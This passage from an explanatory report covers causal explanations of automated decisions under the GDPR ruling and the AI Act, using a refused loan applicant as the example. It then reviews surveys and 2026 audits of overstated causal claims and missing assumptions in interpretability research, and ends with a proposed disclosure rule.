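The following table applies the ruling to the refused loan applicant, who has an income of 40, savings of 10 and a score of 60.

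| What the bank provides | Subject | Would it probably be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "We gave your data equal weight" | Model | No, since the bank counts savings twice |
| The complete code of a complex scoring program | Model | No, since most people could not understand it |
| "We used your income and savings. With an income of 60, or savings of 20, and the other figure unchanged, we would have approved the loan" | Model | Yes |
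| "If you got a pay rise to 50, we would approve the loan" | World | Not alone, since it does not explain how the bank used the data |

The third explanation requires only the bank's program. If the bank also offers recourse, it needs a causal model of how income affects savings, but the ruling does not require the bank to offer recourse.

A counterfactual about the model could still explain too little. If a bank mentions only the closest change that would reverse its decision, the applicant may not learn which other data it used. In Alice's case, the two banks that refuse all women could also give her the same counterfactual, even though only the one that checks credit first used her credit record. To explain the procedure it actually applied, each bank would also have to describe the relevant steps.

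The word "actually" also matters for post-hoc methods, because an explanation from a simpler model that only approximates the bank's program could describe a calculation the bank never made. Counterfactuals from the real program avoid this, and anyone with access to the program can check them by entering the changed data. Companies may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that they must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. It also held that an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

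Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give that person clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it is most useful when a human makes the final decision with help from AI.

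For such decisions, a counterfactual about the model is probably only part of the answer. Suppose a loan officer sees the applicant's score of 60 and refuses the loan. The bank can say that an income of 60 would have raised the score to 80, but it must also explain how the officer used the score. The officer may refuse everyone below 80, or may have refused this applicant mainly because of a missing document, in which case a higher score might have made no difference. The bank therefore needs a causal account of its own decision procedure, including the officer's part in it, but does not need to know how a pay rise would affect the applicant's savings.

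## What surveys and audits of the research report

Surveys review the research as a whole. In 2026, two groups of researchers also audited whether the evidence in interpretability papers supports their causal claims.

### How the surveys divide the field

When Moraffah and colleagues reviewed causal interpretability in 2020, they knew of no other comprehensive review. They sorted the research into four groups. The largest is counterfactual explanations, with 11 of the 25 works in their summary table. Seven works measure how a part of a model, such as a neuron, affects the model's output. Four deal with fairness, and three use causal inference to guarantee or check an interpretation. *Causality Learning* (Xu, Duong and colleagues, 2020) covers much of the same research more briefly and ends with a list of open problems.

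| Survey | Search method | Main groups | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moraffah and colleagues | Not stated | Model components; counterfactual explanations; fairness; guarantees and checks | "Why" questions need causal methods, which are hard to evaluate |
| Xu and colleagues | Not stated | Neural networks; post-hoc methods; visualisation | Causal methods deserve more emphasis, but four problems remain open |
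| Carloni and colleagues | Keyword search of four databases | Causal criticism of XAI; XAI as a source of causal hypotheses; causality as the basis of XAI | The last of these views is the most promising |

Both surveys from 2020 mix explanations of models with explanations of the world. For example, Xu and colleagues include methods that search for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting a target. If the target is loan repayment, the blanket describes borrowers, not the bank's program. Moraffah and colleagues also include a method that estimates how much a treatment helps each patient and then fits a simpler function to the estimates. A count of causal research that explains trained models should exclude such work.

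Of the three, only Carloni and colleagues say how they found their papers. They searched in July 2022 and again in September, and required terms for causality, explanation, explainable AI and machine learning in the title, abstract or keywords. The search returned 222 records. Removing duplicates, a thesis and two book chapters left 107. They then dropped two irrelevant papers, two they could not obtain, 11 that were too short or poor, and 41 out of scope, which left 51.

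They excluded preprints and did not follow up references. Their search would also have missed papers that used the word "interpretability" but never mentioned explainable AI. These rules probably left out most experiments on the internals of language models. A survey led by Aaron Mueller, who also led the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers those experiments and organises them by the internal unit that researchers change.

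### Three views of causality and explanation

Carloni and colleagues found only three papers that openly treat XAI as a starting point for causal research. One of these, by Zednik and Boelsen, contrasts a bank with a medical study. A counterfactual explanation might show that a bank client with twice the income would have got a loan. Zednik and Boelsen regard such an explanation as a perfect guide to causes, because the bank's program makes the decision. In the medical case, an explanation might show that a lower weight would reduce a model's estimate of diabetes risk. Losing weight might still not reduce the real risk, so the explanation only suggests a hypothesis for doctors to test.

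The contrast is useful, but "perfect" is too strong even for the bank. The explanation is a perfect guide to what happens if someone changes the income entry on the form, but not to what happens if the client's real income doubles, because their savings may change too.

Carloni and colleagues prefer the view that XAI should build on causality. Under this view they include work that adds causal tools to existing methods, computes counterfactuals from a structural causal model, or treats access to a causal model as an explanation in itself. They acknowledge that such explanations make sense only if the causal graph does, that people often cannot test the graph's assumptions, and that a graph with hundreds of variables is hard to read.

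Their preference is based on a judgement about which approach has the most potential, not on a comparison of how well the approaches work. Some evidence in the review points the other way. In a pilot study by Taschdjian, people preferred causal explanations only when they saw them as charts, and liked them least of all as text. Carloni's (2025) thesis, *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, reprints the review with the same three views and concludes that explanation and causation are strongly intertwined.

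### Is the field turning causal?

To test Pearl's forecast that causal models will come to dominate AI, we would need to know what share of papers use them each year, but none of the three reviews gives yearly counts. The dates of the works they cite are only a rough substitute. Of the 25 works in Moraffah and colleagues' table, 24 date from 2017 to 2019, and most of the studies Carloni and colleagues discuss date from 2020 to 2022.

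The cluster of recent dates among the surveyed papers suggests that causal work on explanation was growing, but XAI research in general was growing too, so the causal share may not have risen. For example, if causal papers rose from 10 to 30 a year while all XAI papers rose from 100 to 600, the causal share would have fallen from 10% to 5%. Surveys also tend to favour recent work, so the dates are weak evidence even that the number of causal papers grew.

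In 2026, Barez and colleagues divided mechanistic interpretability into six research orientations, including seeking a complete understanding of a model, solving practical proxy tasks, and automating the research. They treated causal verification as a step in studying circuits, not as a separate orientation. This evidence is indirect, but it fits a field in which interventions have become a routine tool, a much weaker development than Pearl predicted.

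### Which gaps from 2020 have researchers filled?

| Gap named in 2020 | Progress since |
|---|---|
| No correct answers to test causal explanations against | Partly filled, by simulated texts and systems and by small networks with known circuits |
| Counterfactual explanations that ignore how features affect each other | Largely filled in theory, but the methods need causal graphs that lenders rarely have |
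| Few counterfactual explanations for recommendation systems and time series | Little sign of progress in the later review by Carloni and colleagues |
| Too little causal reasoning with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things | Little sign of progress in the same review |
| Explanations that only experts understand | Partly filled: researchers now test explanations on lay people, but gains in understanding are often small |

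The last four gaps are the open problems that Xu and colleagues listed. Both 2020 surveys stressed the lack of correct answers, which Xu and colleagues said made evaluation extremely difficult. Moraffah and colleagues found that the usual datasets, such as records of 1,000 German loan applicants, did not include correct counterfactuals or the true effects of a model's parts.

Researchers therefore measured other qualities of a counterfactual explanation, such as how few features it changes, how close it is to the original case, how much it resembles the training data, and how quickly a computer can find it. An explanation can score well on all of these and still be wrong about causes. For the refused loan applicant, the wrong advice to aim for an income of 47 would score better on closeness than the correct advice to aim for 50, because it asks for a smaller change.

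Toker and colleagues' simulated datasets and the network with a known circuit in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark now allow direct tests, but no benchmark can supply the correct counterfactual for a real applicant.

The gap in counterfactual explanations began to close soon after 2020. Carloni and colleagues describe LEWIS, a 2021 system that searches for the smallest changes likely to produce the outcome a person wants, using only features the person can act on. Later recourse methods can also handle unknown equations and several possible graphs. For time series, by contrast, the review describes a study that looks for causal relationships in sensor data and error logs. Xu and colleagues had raised a different question, which was how a model's prediction would change if something in the past had been different.

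### Claims that are stronger than their evidence

Joshi and colleagues checked the wording of papers on the internals of models against the methods behind it, whereas surveys usually accept what papers say about their own results. They took 186 claims from 50 papers published from 2021 to 2026 and placed both the method and the wording of each claim on a rung of Pearl's ladder.

| Rung | Examples of methods | Examples of wording |
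|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Training a classifier (a probe) to read a property from activations | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Activation patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests that a component is necessary, proofs that a mechanism is unique | "encodes", "stores", "the circuit" |

The gap for each claim is

gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method)

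Suppose a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a noun is plural. The gap is 0 if the paper says that this information "is decodable from" the layer, but 2 if it says that the layer "encodes" the information.

Of the 186 claims, one had no method to classify. Among the other 185, 86 had no gap between the claim and its evidence, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two. This means 99 claims (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%) could be read as stronger than their evidence. The average rate was highest for papers on finding circuits (64%) and lowest for applied papers (35%). Such claims were just as common in the body of the papers as in the abstracts, so the limited space in abstracts does not alone explain them.

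An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, did most of the coding by reading the papers, extracting the claims and assigning the rungs. People defined the rungs, reviewed worked examples and arranged for 43 claims to be checked against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction. Seven language models then classified all the claims again from the same instructions. One was Claude Opus 4.5, this time working from a fixed prompt.

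"About half" is the middle of a wide range, because the result depended heavily on which model coded the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large, and Claude Opus 4.5's figure fell from 53.5% to 41.9% on its second attempt. All seven models agreed on whether a claim had a gap in only 47.8% of cases. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.66 for methods but 0.56 for wording, below the 0.6 threshold they had set in advance for substantial agreement. Even close agreement would not prove the coding right, because the models learned from much of the same text.

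The scale is also inconsistent. The coding instructions put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. The probing study of plural nouns would therefore have the largest possible gap under the coding instructions and none under the checklist. Joshi and colleagues also count "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim, although according to another appendix, claiming uniqueness without ruling out alternatives is not a mismatch of rungs. When they reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", the overall rate fell to 47.0%.

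They warn against using the audit as evidence that the findings are unreliable. One paper in their sample described its results in stronger terms than its methods supported, but several other groups replicated the results. The audit measures how easily a reader could draw too strong a conclusion. Such a misreading matters when the reader is deciding whether a model is safe to release, even if specialists understand "encodes" in a weaker sense.

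### Assumptions that papers leave out

Lin and Liu checked whether 10 papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing state the assumptions that their causal claims depend on. The sample includes the studies of the name circuit in GPT-2 (Wang and colleagues), Alpaca's price comparisons, and misleading directions (Makelov and colleagues).

None of the 10 papers had a section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would establish the causal claim. Six discussed some of their assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim, without explaining why the score would establish one. Another three did so with some caveats. The other two clearly separated scores from causal evidence, and both were written to criticise such scores.

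A single person coded these papers, and at least one code looks too harsh. Lin and Liu record no test in Wang and colleagues' study that could have counted against its assumptions. But Lin and Liu list completeness of the circuit as an assumption of activation patching, and Wang and colleagues did test whether their circuit was complete.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers independently. The coders also found no dedicated section on assumptions, which Lin and Liu call the robust part of their results. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract does not list a paper's sections, so the coders would probably have found none even if every paper had one. The evidence that these sections are missing therefore comes almost entirely from the first 10 papers. Even if those had been a random sample, finding none would be compatible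 with about a quarter of all papers having such a section. Lin and Liu accept that the 10 papers do not support any estimate for the whole field, because they chose them deliberately.

The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same code 57% of the time, but would have done so about 42% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

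kappa = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.26

When another person coded the same 30 papers, agreement with the earlier codes on this point was barely above chance (kappa = 0.08). Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise. Unclear assumptions may be part of the reason, but vague coding rules and the lack of full texts could produce the same disagreement.

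The two coders agreed somewhat better on whether papers used scores in place of causal evidence (a kappa of 0.43). Lin and Liu counted 19 of the 30 papers as doing so when they resolved disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 when they did not. The lower count includes all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching have made its users more careful, though the numbers are too small to show this.

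Both audits come from papers that argue for reform, and their authors chose which papers to audit. A better audit would draw papers at random and have several coders read the full texts, including some with no stake in the result.

### A rule for disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu take their proposed remedy from econometrics. An economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages has to say why the people who joined it are comparable with those who did not. Readers can then dispute that assumption even if they accept all the calculations. Lin and Liu want conferences to require five things of interpretability papers:

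1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the results change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
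5. The authors discuss how their conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

They apply the rule to Wang and colleagues' study of the name circuit. The abstract would describe the claim about the circuit as causal and based on activation patching, and the main text would list the method's three assumptions. The table adds what the original study and later research found about each assumption.

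| Assumption | Evidence | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit includes every route that the model uses for the task | The circuit failed the hardest tests of completeness | It is a large part of the mechanism, not all of it |
| The intervention does not activate dormant routes | Backup name movers take over when researchers disable the regular ones | Disabling a head can make it look less important than it is |
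| A preference for the right name over the wrong one captures the behaviour | GPT-2 prefers the right name to the wrong one more often than it gives the right name as its answer | The circuit explains the choice between two names better than it explains whether the model answers correctly |

Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel routes. This is unfair, since Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers themselves. But they left readers to connect that discovery with the claim about the circuit, and the rule would have required Wang and colleagues to state the connection. The rule would not have revealed the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found later, but readers would have known that the result depended on there being no parallel routes.

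Unlike the rule, the checklist by Joshi and colleagues asks authors to state the exact quantity they measured and where the result stops applying. For the GPT-2 study, the quantity would be the average change in the model's preference for the right name, and the result would apply only to one small model and sentences of a particular form. A list of assumptions does not make these limits clear, so authors would do well to use both the rule and the checklist.

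Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering and does not need the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language, and that other authors can describe their results without it. Authors could try to avoid the rule while still using words such as "encodes", which many readers understand causally. The first requirement makes this harder, because authors have to state in the abstract which kind of claim they are making.

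Lin and Liu also acknowledge that authors might fill the new section with standard phrases, and they want reviewers to tell real disclosures from empty ones. For the GPT-2 study, the statement "we assume that patching isolates the circuit" would satisfy the rule only in form. A useful disclosure would describe the backup name movers and explain how they affect the estimate of each head's importance.
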